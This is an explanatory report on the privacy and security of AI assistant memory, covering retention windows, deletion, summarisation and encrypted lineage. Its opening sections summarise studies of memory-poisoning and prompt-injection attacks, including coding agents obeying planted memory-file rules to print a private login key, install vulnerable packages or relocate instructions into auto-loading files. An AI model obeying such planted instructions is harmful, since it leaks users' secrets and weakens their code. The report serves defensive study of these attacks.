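Telling the model not to save things from documents barely reduces its usefulness. With such warnings in the system prompt, every model still saved what users directly asked it to save in at least 98.6% of cases. But the protection was uneven, and the table shows how often three models saved planted preferences and beliefs when the attacker had adapted the document to the defence.

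| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | 90.4% | 98.8% | 6.6% |
| Warning improved by automated trial and error | 15.2% | 64.6% | 0% |
| Short warning, with the document marked as untrusted | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0% |

The improved warning had held Kimi K2.6 to 6.2% before the attacker adapted, so a test with a fixed set of attacks would have made the warning look ten times better than it was. Combining the warning with marking the document kept working for these three models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still saved 56.4% of the planted memories.

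Scanning documents with a separate model before they reached the assistant did better in tests. The best scanner, Gemma 4 26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the documents with an attack and none of the harmless ones. But those attacks came from 20 fixed templates, and nobody tried changing them to get past the scanner.

Warnings and scanners are worth having because they take few resources and leave fewer planted memories for labelling to contain. They can't replace labelling where a leak would be serious, since an attacker may need only one document that gets through.

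### Instructions in the memory files of coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep much of their memory in plain text files in the user's project. Some of these files load at the start of every session. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found that it was hard to make either agent copy an instruction from untrusted text into these files, but that an instruction already there often worked.

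The evidence for the first half of that finding is thin. The researchers made some early attempts, reported no success rate for them, and then placed the instructions in the files themselves. Pulipaka and colleagues got GPT-5.5 to save planted memories more than nine times in ten, using attacks found by automated search. The two studies tested different kinds of memory, and agents may well guard project files more closely than notes about a user. But a few failed manual attempts are weak evidence that agents would resist an attacker who can automate thousands.

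An attacker can also get text into the files without fooling the agent. Developers copy instruction files from public repositories, and a malicious software package can write to the files directly. Researchers at Cisco demonstrated the package attack against Claude Code's memory, and Anthropic closed that gap.

The attack closest to a data leak was a rule that every new program must read the user's private login key and print it, though the test didn't send the key to anyone. The table shows the results of ten trials per model. In each trial, the agent wrote a program, had a harmless session and then wrote another program.

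| Model | Followed the rule, first program | Followed the rule, second program | Rule still in the file afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Haiku became less careful over time. The researchers think the rule looked normal by the second program because the project already contained code that read the key. Opus refused every time but left the rule in place. When it recognised a different planted rule, it told the user and asked whether to delete it. A rule left in place carries over to the next session, which may run on a cheaper model that obeys it. The two GPT models usually deleted the key-reading rule and wrote a safety rule in its place.

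A model that refused the login-key rule could still follow less obvious ones. In single-session tests, Opus installed an outdated package with known security holes in nine of ten trials, and GPT-5.5 recommended a planted credit card in all ten. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it moved the instruction to install it into a file that loads automatically, where it would have more influence.

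Newer models don't seem to have solved this. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026) tested Claude Code (running on Sonnet 5.5) and OpenCode with memory files that presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages, while OpenCode almost never mentioned it where the developer would see it. Even agents that called the file an attack sometimes went on to write vulnerable code, so a warning doesn't prove that the agent ignored the instruction.

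Gadgil and colleagues recommend that a person review every change to the most influential files, and that less trusted files supply facts but never override safety rules. Programmers already review code changes this way. The office assistant's memory is harder to review because it grows with every conversation and Ruth may never look at it.

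## How much exposure does a shorter retention window remove?

If Ruth never looks through the assistant's memory, a planted instruction or a diagnosis she would rather it forgot can stay there unnoticed. A retention limit deletes both without anyone having to find them. How well this works depends on how long the limit is and what restarts the countdown.

### What starts and restarts the clock

Software can limit the life of a memory in four main ways.

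| Rule | When an item leaves | What restarts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | A set time after the software saved it | Only saving the same fact again |
| Sliding window | A set time after its last use | Every retrieval |
| Gradual decay | When its score, which falls with age, drops below a threshold | Retrieval, if the score takes use into account |
| Size budget | When other items need the space | No clock, though recent use may protect an item |

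Suppose Ruth mentions her dialysis on 1 March and the limit is 30 days. With fixed expiry, the note disappears on 31 March, and in April the assistant starts offering her Tuesday mornings to colleagues again. A sliding window avoids this, because the assistant retrieves the note whenever it schedules a meeting for her. But then the notes it uses most never expire, however sensitive they are, and neither do planted instructions that it keeps retrieving. Lin and colleagues warn that rules based on recent or frequent use may keep an attacker's entries and discard legitimate ones.

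Under gradual decay, an item's score after *t* days might be *v*·e^(−*λt*), where *v* is its initial importance and *λ* sets the speed of decay. With a half-life of 30 days and a deletion threshold of 1, an item that starts at 2 is deleted after 30 days and one that starts at 8 after 90. Ruth's dialysis affects many of her tasks, so a program that rates importance could easily keep it longer than almost anything else in the store. If the software uses the score only to rank search results, the model rarely sees old items, but a thief can still copy them because they are never deleted.

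A size budget does not limit how long a note is kept. A budget of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) holds 640 notes of 50 tokens each. If the oldest notes are deleted first, each note lasts 64 days when the assistant saves ten a day, or 21 months when it saves one a day.

Summarising can restart any of these retention periods, because a summary is a new record. If the software dates the summary from the day it was written, a fact summarised on its 29th day is kept for another 30 days, and summarising it again each month could preserve it indefinitely. To prevent this, the software can give each summary the earliest expiry date among its sources.

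### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose an assistant saves *r* = 10 sensitive items a day and deletes each one *W* days later. Once it has run for at least *W* days, its store holds *rW* items. An attacker who copies the store once gets all of them. An attacker who keeps access for another *d* days also gets everything saved in that time, for a total of *r*(*W* + *d*) items.

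| Attacker | 365-day window | 30-day window | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the store once | 3,650 items | 300 items | 92% |
| Stays another 30 days | 3,950 items | 600 items | 85% |
| Stays another 365 days | 7,300 items | 3,950 items | 46% |

The shorter window keeps 3,350 items from the attacker in every row, but those items make up a smaller share of the total when the attacker stays longer. A short window therefore helps most when the defender also detects intruders quickly.

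The example assumes that the assistant saves items at a steady rate, that the items are all different and equally sensitive, and that the attacker can read the whole store. It also assumes that expiry deletes every copy. The overview *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists search-index entries and backup snapshots among what deletion must cover.

Real stores will differ from these assumptions. If Ruth mentions dialysis every week, both windows will nearly always contain it. The shorter one mainly removes things she mentioned once, such as a job she applied for last autumn. It may also reduce exposure less against an attacker who can only ask questions. With only the 30 requests that MEXTRA used, an attacker might get about as many records from a store of 300 as from one of 3,650. A short window would then keep old records from leaking without greatly reducing the total number that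 leak.

A planted instruction matters only if something triggers it before it expires. If the chance of that is *p* each day, independently of other days, the probability that it is triggered within a retention window of *W* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*W*. With *p* = 2%, this is about 13% for a 7-day window, 45% for 30 days and over 99% for 365 days.

These results depend heavily on *p*, which the attacker can influence by choosing the trigger. If the user raises the chosen topic on 20% of days, the instruction takes effect within a 7-day window 79% of the time. The attacks that Piet and colleagues tested still worked after 100 harmless sessions, which would take 25 days at four sessions a day. *p* may also vary over the year. An instruction triggered by a conversation about tax returns would probably expire unused under a 30-day window, unless the attacker planted it just before the filing deadline.

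A sliding window can undo much of the benefit. Suppose that on another 10% of days a search retrieves the instruction without triggering it. With fixed expiry after 30 days, the probability that it takes effect is still 45%. If each retrieval restarts the 30 days, the instruction expires only after 30 days in a row without one. The chance of such a gap before the next retrieval is 0.88³⁰, or about 2%. Otherwise, the next retrieval triggers the instruction one time in six and merely renews it five times in six. The probability *P* that it eventually takes effect therefore satisfies

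*P* = 0.978 × (1/6 + 5*P*/6)

which gives *P* ≈ 88%. For sensitive or untrusted items, fixed expiry is therefore the safer choice, even though it sometimes makes users repeat themselves.

### What simulated agents show about forgetting

No published study appears to vary the length of a retention window and measure how much leaks. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) observes that earlier audits of agent memory mostly tested fixed configurations. The "privacy half-life" in *PrivDrift* (2026) measures how far a single conversation must drift from a secret before the leakage rate falls to a tenth of its starting level and stays there. It doesn't measure the effect of time in storage.

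The closest experiment, in *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025), varied the size of the memory rather than the retention window. It compared six rules for deciding what to delete when an agent's memory exceeds its budget. Each rule was run ten times at each budget, from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, for a total of 300 runs. In each run, 15 simulated agents took part in scenarios such as social gatherings, joint projects and crises.

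The privacy score is 1 minus the ratio of violations to opportunities for a violation. An opportunity is a turn in which someone asks for sensitive content or it is likely to come up. Violations include disclosing the content, keeping it past its stated limit and ignoring a request to delete it. The table shows the five rules with published averages.

| Rule | What it deletes first | Privacy score | Coherence | Goals completed |
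|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least recently used | Items unused for longest | 0.780 | 0.501 | 5.8% |
| Hybrid | Stale items, then the least important, after condensing similar ones | 0.768 | 0.590 | 6.9% |
| First in, first out | The oldest items | 0.752 | 0.529 | 6.1% |
| Priority decay | Items that rate low on type, recency and use | 0.737 | 0.604 | 7.1% |
| Random | Any item | 0.722 | 0.667 | 7.8% |

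The differences in privacy scores are well within chance (*p* = 0.485), so the data give little support for Alqithami's suggestion to delete the least recently used items where privacy is critical. Like the sliding window, this rule also has the weakness of keeping whatever the agent continues to retrieve.

The size of the budget had no significant effect on privacy either. This doesn't contradict the worked example, because the score mostly reflects what agents revealed in conversation, and an agent retrieves only a limited number of memories at a time, however many it has. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a smaller memory makes agents reveal less in conversation, and it doesn't test what a breach would expose. A thief who copied a full store of 32,000 tokens would still get 16 times as much text as from a full store of 2,000.

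The results call for caution for other reasons too. The agents completed fewer than 8% of their goals under every rule, so they represent useful assistants poorly. A language model judged coherence, and the users were simulated. The paper is also inconsistent about its main result. Its abstract gives the hybrid rule the best overall score, about 0.911, but its results table gives that rule 0.589, the lowest of the five. Random deletion scores highest in the table, partly because using less computation raises the overall score.

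### How an agent's replies lead users to disclose more

Expiry acts only after the assistant has saved something, so a designer can also try to make it save less. This is difficult partly because an agent with a memory influences what its users tell it. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) studied this with 300 simulated users, each based on a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. Each user had 24 personal attributes, such as age, income, citizenship and health insurance, and made 80 everyday requests to an assistant.

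The assistant wrote a summary after each session. It read the earlier summaries before answering in one condition but not in the other. A language model then tried to infer the 24 attributes from the full set of summaries. Both conditions kept the same kind of record and used the same requests, so any difference in what the model inferred came from how the conversations went.

On average across four assistants, the model correctly inferred 59.3% of the attributes with memory and 53.3% without it. The average gives less weight to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. The difference is one or two extra facts per user, and it generally grew with the number of sessions. Most of what the record revealed would have been there without memory, because users disclosed it while asking for help.

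The extra disclosures came about because the assistant brought up details it had stored. Suppose Ruth once mentions feeling tired after treatment. Weeks later the assistant suggests a walk "on a day without dialysis", and she replies that Fridays are best because Thursday's session wipes her out. Her reply confirms what she had only hinted at, and the new summary records it. In the study, 38.1% of the memory-based replies carried forward something from an earlier session. Users' opening messages disclosed specific values about equally often with and without memory, but later messages did so 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without it.

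Each mention of an attribute by the assistant also made later mentions more likely, and those drew out further disclosures. When the researchers edited every mention of some attributes out of the assistant's replies for ten sessions, first disclosures of those attributes fell 2.3 times as much as they would have if each mention affected only the user's next message.

Declining to discuss an attribute doesn't reliably protect users. In runs where the simulated users tried not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it in 21% of cases, compared with 7% for those who had it. When users declined, the model correctly identified 41% of the uninsured, up from 27%, but only 71% of the insured, down from 90%. Refusals therefore tended to go with the model either correctly inferring that a user was uninsured or wrongly inferring it about someone who had insurance.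 These are associations, and because Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, real people may decline for different reasons.

A small trial with real people suggests the same. Eight participants brought their own requests to an assistant over 30 sessions, with its memory alternating between on and off every five sessions. They had agreed not to state any of eight attributes directly. The model made its first correct inference of an attribute 31 times with memory on and 7 times with it off, and the count was higher with memory on for every participant. The sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect.

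This loop could also weaken a retention window, though Kaneko and colleagues didn't test expiry. Each time Ruth confirms an old fact, the assistant may save it again with a new date. Even a fixed 30-day limit would then behave like a sliding one for facts the assistant often mentions.

### Saving less or mentioning less

The researchers compared three ways to weaken the loop, using two of the assistants. One removed clues to the 24 attributes from users' messages, another removed them from the summaries before storage, and the third told the assistant not to state, assume or ask about an attribute unless the user raised it. A separate model rated the replies from 1 to 5. A coherent reply fits and builds on what the user said in earlier sessions.

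| Set-up | Attributes inferred | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, no protection | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Clues removed from messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Clues removed from summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Assistant told not to mention attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Kaneko and colleagues favour the instruction because it brings leakage down to the level without memory and keeps most of memory's benefit. It is also easy to deploy. Removing clues from the summaries left slightly less to infer, but the assistant then lost much of its ability to pick up where the user left off. The instruction looks like the better choice for a general assistant, though the lower leakage from removing clues might justify the loss of continuity in a store of medical or legal conversations. Kaneko and colleagues didn't test the two together.

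The instruction doesn't stop the assistant from storing whatever a user volunteers, which is why about half the attributes could still be inferred. It also had less effect on one assistant's records when a stronger reader, the model Kimi K3, examined them. Kimi K3 inferred 62% of the attributes without the instruction and 58% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Overwriting or deleting facts when newer ones replaced them did not remove the effect. In a variant using Mem0, which does this, the record still revealed 10 percentage points more with memory than without it, compared with 8 to 11 points more in a store that deleted nothing. Retrieving only the five most relevant summaries for each message narrowed the gap to 3 to 6 points, probably because the assistant had fewer old facts to bring up.

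### What ChatGPT keeps and for how long

A product can have several retention periods at once. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Memory in ChatGPT* give different rules for chats, files and memories. The table combines them with the rules for OpenAI's API, which developers use to build their own applications, as the company described them in 2025.

| Data | How long OpenAI keeps it | After deletion |
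|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or archived chat | Until the user or a workspace policy deletes it | Up to 30 days more |
| Saved memory | No stated limit | Logs for up to 30 days |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | – |
| API logs | 30 days | – |
| API with zero data retention | Not stored | – |

All the retention periods have exceptions for legal or security reasons. OpenAI may also keep a deleted chat if it had already removed the details linking the chat to the user's account.

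The 30 days that deleted chats may remain on OpenAI's systems matter more when the retention window is short. A user who deletes every chat after a week may still have up to 37 days of chats there. If the user shares ten sensitive items a day, a breach that reached data awaiting deletion could expose 370 items instead of 70. The assistant could no longer retrieve the deleted chats, so the delay does not affect leaks through conversation.

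ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from. If Ruth deletes the chat about her dialysis, the saved memory can remain, and if she deletes only the memory, the chat still mentions her dialysis. OpenAI advises users to delete both and to remove the information from any files or connected apps. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

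ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes it bring up a fact less often without deleting the source. The option resembles the instruction that worked well in the disclosure study, so it may reduce further disclosures. But a breach could still expose the source, and a user could easily mistake the option for deletion.

Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces decide how long to keep conversations, but Slack's listing for the ChatGPT app gives a minimum of 90 days for workspaces. At ten items a day, the store would hold 900 items under that minimum, three times as many as with the 30-day window in the example.

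### When a court overrides the window

A legal hold is a duty to preserve data that may be evidence, and it overrides a company's normal deletion schedule. In 2025 a US court imposed one on OpenAI in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other plaintiffs. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order required the company to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely, including chats that users had deleted and that OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days.

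The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most API customers. It didn't apply to Enterprise or Edu, or to API customers with zero data retention. Deleting a message could therefore have different results depending on the product, and users couldn't have learned this from the 30-day period alone.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but as of October 2025 it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September because the plaintiffs continued to demand it. This set excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If a user disclosed ten sensitive items a day and deleted every chat immediately, six months of preserved data would contain about 1,800 items. Without the order, at most 300 would have been awaiting deletion at any time.

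OpenAI, which opposed the order, said it kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. If so, the hold didn't give ChatGPT access to deleted chats, so neither a prying colleague nor a planted instruction could retrieve them through the assistant. But the hold did lengthen the period in which an intruder or a later court order might reach them.

The order had no effect on API content under zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing to preserve. But zero data retention covers only what the model provider stores. If the finance team's assistant calls a model this way, its own store still holds Ruth's notes, and a court could order her employer to preserve them.

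## What survives after a memory is summarised or deleted?

Suppose Ruth changes her mind and asks the assistant to forget that she is on dialysis. The software deletes her note and reports that it is gone. By then the fact may exist in five forms, and deleting the note removes at most one of them.

| Copy | How it came about | What happens when the software deletes the note |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | The software saved Ruth's note | It disappears from the assistant's memory |
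| Summary | A maintenance job condensed the note with others | It stays, because it is a separate record, often with no link back to the note |
| Embedding | The software turned the text into numbers for searching | Many search indexes only mark the entry as deleted and skip it from then on |
| Cache entry | The software kept an answer that mentioned dialysis | It stays, because the cache is separate from the memory store |
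| Backup | A nightly job copied the whole store | It stays, because operators rarely alter old backups |

The assistant can still use the summary and the cached answer, so either can leak in conversation just as the note could. The embedding and the backup are mainly a risk if someone gets hold of the files. The note may also still be in those files, because a database usually marks a deleted row's space as free and overwrites it only when it needs the room.

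In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) ran a small test of deletion in Mem0 with its default on-disk storage. They gave it six messages containing three secrets: a door code, a building manager's name and a confirmation number from a vet. They then searched for memories about each secret and used Mem0's delete command on every match. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files. Mem0 keeps a history of changes in a second database, and its delete command writes the text of the deleted memory there.

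Embeddings can reveal a secret even though they look like meaningless numbers. In a test with 35 secrets, the attacker had to pick the true sentence for each secret from 100 that differed only in their numbers and names. The attacker restored entries that the search index had only marked as deleted, then picked correctly for 26 of the 35 secrets.

Deleted chats can also be recovered from chatbot apps that run entirely on the user's phone. Keverenge (2026), in *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted*, describes a Georgia Tech tool that does this. In one experiment it recovered 26 facts the user had shared, though the original session could access only 14. The tool needs forensic access to the phone, and the experiment does not apply to cloud chatbots.

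### What summarising removes

Summarising adds another copy of a fact, but it can also drop details that an attacker would want. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* measures both effects using 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term memory, with three canaries hidden in each. Each canary was a random code, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, which the user in the chat called a private session token.

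The agent stored each history in one of three forms: the user's full messages, key facts about the user, or one sentence per session. The attacker, who could only ask questions, asked for the code directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, or disguised questions as debugging commands. The table gives averages over searches that returned one, three or six records.

| Model | Measure | Full messages | Key facts | One sentence per session |
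|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary questions answered correctly | 57% | 52% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Canaries extracted | 73% | 29% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary questions answered correctly | 59% | 54% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | Canaries extracted | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (100 histories) | Ordinary questions answered correctly | 63% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (100 histories) | Canaries extracted | 68% | 24% | 8% |

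With Gemma and GPT-4o mini, storing key facts reduced extraction by about 60% and recall by about five percentage points. With Llama, recall fell by 12 points, partly because of which 100 histories it was given. Shortening each session to one sentence barely reduced extraction any further with Gemma but almost eliminated it with GPT-4o mini, so storing key facts looks like the more dependable choice.

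Summarising also changed the effect of retrieving more records. When Gemma's store held full messages, going from one record per search to six raised recall from 46% to 66% and extraction from 47% to 90%. When it held only key facts, extraction hardly changed, because a search can't return a code that the summary left out. But on a second dataset with longer histories, extraction from key facts rose from 20% to 34% as searches returned more records.

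The 60% figure probably overstates how well summarising would protect Ruth. There is little reason to keep a random code in a summary, but a good summary of Ruth would include "has dialysis twice a week". Some of the study's results support this. As Gemma's summaries got shorter, its recall of exact strings fell from 40% to 32%, while its recall of facts it could paraphrase stayed at about 44%.

Ameur and colleagues planted secrets that were more like ordinary facts, such as "my new apartment door code is" followed by a number and the building manager's name. The model Qwen2.5-7B copied 60 of the 71 secrets exactly into a summary or extracted fact. The two studies used different models and measures, so they aren't directly comparable, but it would be unwise to count on a summary leaving out a diagnosis.

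### Deleting the summary as well

The researchers then had the agent forget the canaries in 50 of the histories and repeated the attacks. They compared five ways of deleting. These are the results for Gemma with key facts in its store:

| Method | What the software does | Canaries still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Nothing | 21% |
| Raw text only | Removes the code from the original messages | 21% |
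| Rewriting | Cleans the original messages and summarises the affected sessions again | 0% |
| Full purge | Removes the code from messages and summaries, and drops any record left empty | 0% |
| Redaction | Replaces the code with a "redacted" marker in messages and summaries | 0% |

Deleting only the raw text made no difference, as the attacker could recover 21% both before and after the deletion. GPT-4o mini gave almost the same result, with 22% still recoverable. When the store held full messages and no summaries, deleting the raw text lowered extraction from 79% to zero.

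All three methods that dealt with the summaries reached zero, so a designer can choose among them on other grounds. Rewriting requires a call to a language model for each affected session but leaves the summaries readable. Redaction takes less computation, but the marker shows readers that something was removed.

Fifty histories is a small sample, but a bigger limitation is that the software only had to remove a known string from every record. A real request may not involve such a string. Ruth's summaries might mention a "kidney condition", "treatment days" or a preference for afternoons, and the software would have to recognise each of these as the fact she wants to delete. The attacks also used only conversation, so they didn't test what remained in embeddings or caches.

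### Hidden from the assistant but not erased

Some software "forgets" information without deleting it. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) describes an agent that replaces old tool results with short notes but keeps the exact originals in a recoverable archive. In one debugging task, the agent ended with a context of about 232,000 tokens instead of 912,000. This is a sensible way to save money, but it would mislead a user who had asked for information to be deleted.

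Telling a model to ignore a fact does not reliably stop it from revealing that fact. In one part of *MemLeak*, a benchmark on forgetting in agents that store images, a model kept the entire conversation in its context with an instruction to forget certain facts. It revealed them in answer to 17.0% of 1,053 direct questions. Four systems that deleted the text revealed them in answer to less than 1%.

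That second figure still doesn't prove that the facts were gone. An assistant may fail to answer a question because its search missed what remains. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates these two possibilities. It contains 456 secrets in 15 fictional conversations averaging about 2,900 messages each. At least one message states each secret outright, and about eight others support it without stating it. In Ruth's case, the supporting messages could be a taxi to the hospital every Tuesday, a question about low-potassium recipes and a search for holiday flats near a renal unit.

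No single supporting message gave a secret away, but a model that read them together could work out 96% to 99% of the secrets. There were also many ways to do so, with about 16 sufficient combinations per secret. Let *D* be the messages that state the secret. A deletion *X* removes the secret only if

*D* ⊆ *X* and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every sufficient combination *S*

To remove a secret, an agent must delete every message that states it and at least one message from each combination that reveals it. Deleting three well-chosen supporting messages is enough on average, and no secret requires deleting more than five.

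Zhang and colleagues first deleted the messages that stated each secret, along with everything derived from them. They then ran a further cleanup, in which the software searched memory using a request like Ruth's, "forget that…", and a language model picked ten of the top 20 messages to delete. After each stage, a model answered a multiple-choice question about each secret twice, once using the assistant's own search and once without the search but with every surviving memory that came from the messages stating or supporting the secret.

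The table includes five memory designs, from plain stores of the whole conversation to LightMem, which keeps only condensed summaries. The ranges in the table cover four models.

| Memory design | Statement deleted: assistant answers | Statement deleted: recoverable | After cleanup: assistant answers | After cleanup: recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, searched by message | 57–60% | 96–99% | 8–11% | 41–46% |
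| Full text, searched by session | 17–29% | 97–99% | 4–11% | 54–64% |
| MemoryBank (full text and daily summaries) | 40–44% | 93–99% | 13–17% | 72–76% |
| Nemori (text rewritten as narratives) | 53–65% | 85–94% | 25–33% | 52–57% |
| LightMem (condensed summaries) | 63–77% | 89–94% | 20–23% | 39–43% |

In the first design, the messages that survived the cleanup still supported more than four in ten secrets, though questioning the assistant would have suggested that about nine in ten were gone. Summaries can't be the cause, because that design doesn't make any.

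The cleanup failed mostly because it searched for messages similar to the request. Such a search finds messages on the same topic, but the evidence may share only a name with the request. In one case, the user asked the assistant to forget that the company had hired a firm owned by the chief financial officer's wife. Separate messages revealed who had hired the firm, who owned it and who was married to whom. These messages ranked between 3rd and 141st in similarity to the request. The top 20 results included two of them, each supporting a different fact, and the model deleted both. But a second message supported each fact, so the secret could still be inferred. When the search returned 50 messages, the model found and deleted both messages supporting one of the facts, and the secret could no longer be inferred.

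In a test on 144 of the secrets, deleting all 20 messages in the search results still left 43% to 51% of the secrets recoverable with the first design and LightMem, and 66% to 72% with MemoryBank. Letting the model pick its ten from 60 messages instead of 20 reduced recovery by 12 to 24 percentage points. Following the names in a request from one message to the next might reduce it further, though nobody has tested this.

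These figures are close to a worst case. The model received exactly the relevant memories, whereas an intruder would have to find them among thousands, though one with a copy of the store could search it as many times as they liked. The model also chose from a list that included the right answer, which is more like confirming a suspicion than discovering a secret. And the researchers wrote the evidence trails, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often real conversations contain them.

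### Facts that survive in pictures

If an agent saves images as well as text, a deleted fact can survive in more places. *MemLeak* tests this with 300 facts about 38 invented users, each with a small collection of generated images. In one example, a user asks the agent to forget a preference for diving in warm tropical water. The agent deletes the text and every image filed under that fact, but keeps pictures of a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline that it had filed under other facts. A model shown those pictures inferred the preference.

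| What the system deletes | Facts recoverable from the remaining images |
|---|---|
| The text only | 48.7% |
| The text and the fact's own images | 12.0% |
| The above, plus images that a model judges to be related | 2.0% |

The model recovered none of the facts without images and 0.3% with other users' images, so it wasn't guessing. Results were similar for stock photographs (10.6%) and generated images (12.0%). Nobody has tried this with people's own photo collections.

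The remaining text leaked even more deleted facts than the images did. The model recovered 18.3% of the deleted facts from the user's other stored facts alone. Of the 36 facts that leaked through images, 17 couldn't be recovered from the text, so an audit that read only text would have missed them.

Having a model check the remaining images works, but the model flagged 21% of them for removal, a little over one image per forgotten fact. Five of the six remaining leaks involved facts that had not leaked before the check, so some of the last 2% may be noise in the scoring.

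It is debatable whether an inference like this counts as a failed deletion. *MemLeak* treats a fact as leaked if anyone can reconstruct it from the same user's remaining data, but this is a technical standard, not a legal one. Ruth might reasonably want the assistant to forget her diagnosis but keep her holiday photos and hospital taxi bookings. A product could show her the related items and let her choose which to delete, which seems better than deleting them automatically or telling her that nothing remains.

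### Making derived copies unreadable

The software could delete derived copies more reliably if it knew where they all were. Ameur and colleagues built a system, LinEra, that avoids having to find them. It encrypts every memory and ties the key of each derived copy to the keys of whatever the copy came from. If *k*₁, …, *k*ₘ are the keys of the sources, the key of the new memory is

*k* = *H*(*k*₁, …, *k*ₘ, *r*)

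Here *H* is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and *r* is a value the software computes for this memory from a master secret. An original message has no sources, so its key is its own value *r*.

To forget Ruth's message, LinEra changes the master secret so that it can no longer produce that message's key. The master secret works like the root of a tree, which generates two branches, each of which generates two more, and so on for 32 levels until there is one leaf for every possible memory. LinEra discards the root and keeps only the branches that lead away from the path to Ruth's leaf, at most 32 of them. These can still generate every leaf except Ruth's.

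Without the key to a message, nobody can compute the key to a summary that drew on it, or to a profile that drew on the summary. The encrypted copies in earlier backups can't be read either. LinEra also encrypts embeddings in groups, with a key that depends on every memory in the group. When some of those memories are forgotten, LinEra rebuilds the group without them. In a store of a million items, forgetting one message took about nine milliseconds.

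This depends on recording the sources of each summary correctly. LinEra's strict rule counts as a source everything that was in the model's context when it wrote the summary, whether or not the model seems to have used it. If a message was never in the context and never influenced anything that was, the summary can't contain information from it. The alternative is to guess, for example by counting only the three items most similar to the summary.

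In one experiment, researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write an agent's memory, either from whole sessions or from windows of four consecutive messages. The agent then had to forget the messages containing the secrets. An attacker received every file and the current keys.

| Method | Secrets recovered, whole sessions | Secrets recovered, four-message windows |
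|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| A separate key for each record | 67 of 71 | 69 of 71 |
| LinEra, guessing the sources | 13 of 71 | 0 of 71 |
| LinEra, strict rule | 0 of 71 | 0 of 71 |

Encrypting each record with its own key, a common way to erase data from backups, hardly helped. Deleting the original message's key made that message unreadable, but the model's copies had their own keys. When LinEra inferred the sources, no exact secrets leaked, but for 13 of them the attacker could still learn the topic, for example that the user had a new door code.

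A mathematical proof supports the strict rule's result, so the result doesn't depend on 71 examples. The proof assumes that the attacker never obtains the master secret from before the deletion. If the nightly backup includes that secret along with the encrypted memories, anyone who steals the backup can read everything in it. The secret therefore needs separate storage, such as a security chip, with no old copies. The software must also have access to the model's whole context, because a tool that reads memory some other way would break the chain of sources.

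### How much else disappears

The strict rule also deletes memories that merely shared a context with the forgotten message. If Ruth's dialysis came up in the same session as the budget, forgetting the dialysis would erase the session's summary, including the part about the budget.

The size of this loss depends on how many original messages lie behind each memory, counting those that reached it through earlier summaries. If there are *f* of them and the user forgets a random share *p* of all messages, the memory survives with probability of about

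(1 − *p*)^*f*

When the user deletes 1% of messages, a memory drawn from four messages survives 96% of the time, while one drawn from 200 survives only 13% of the time. Whole-session summaries drew on about 182 messages on average, compared with about four for summaries of four-message windows. The whole-session figure was so high because the model also read earlier summaries when writing new ones.

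The table shows how this affected the agent's answers. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. It covers only questions whose supporting messages all survived.

| | Whole sessions | Four-message windows |
|---|---|---|
| Derived memories lost after forgetting 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
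| Score after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Score after forgetting 1% and rewriting lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Score after forgetting 10% | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| Score after forgetting 10% and rewriting lost memories | 27.3 | 31.9 |

With whole sessions, forgetting 1% of messages halved the quality of answers to questions unrelated to what the user wanted to forget. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages repaired almost all the damage. This took 19 minutes on one data-centre chip after forgetting 1% of messages, and 27 minutes after forgetting 10%. Rewriting works only if the agent still has the original messages, so it is harder to combine with a short retention window or a store that keeps only summaries.

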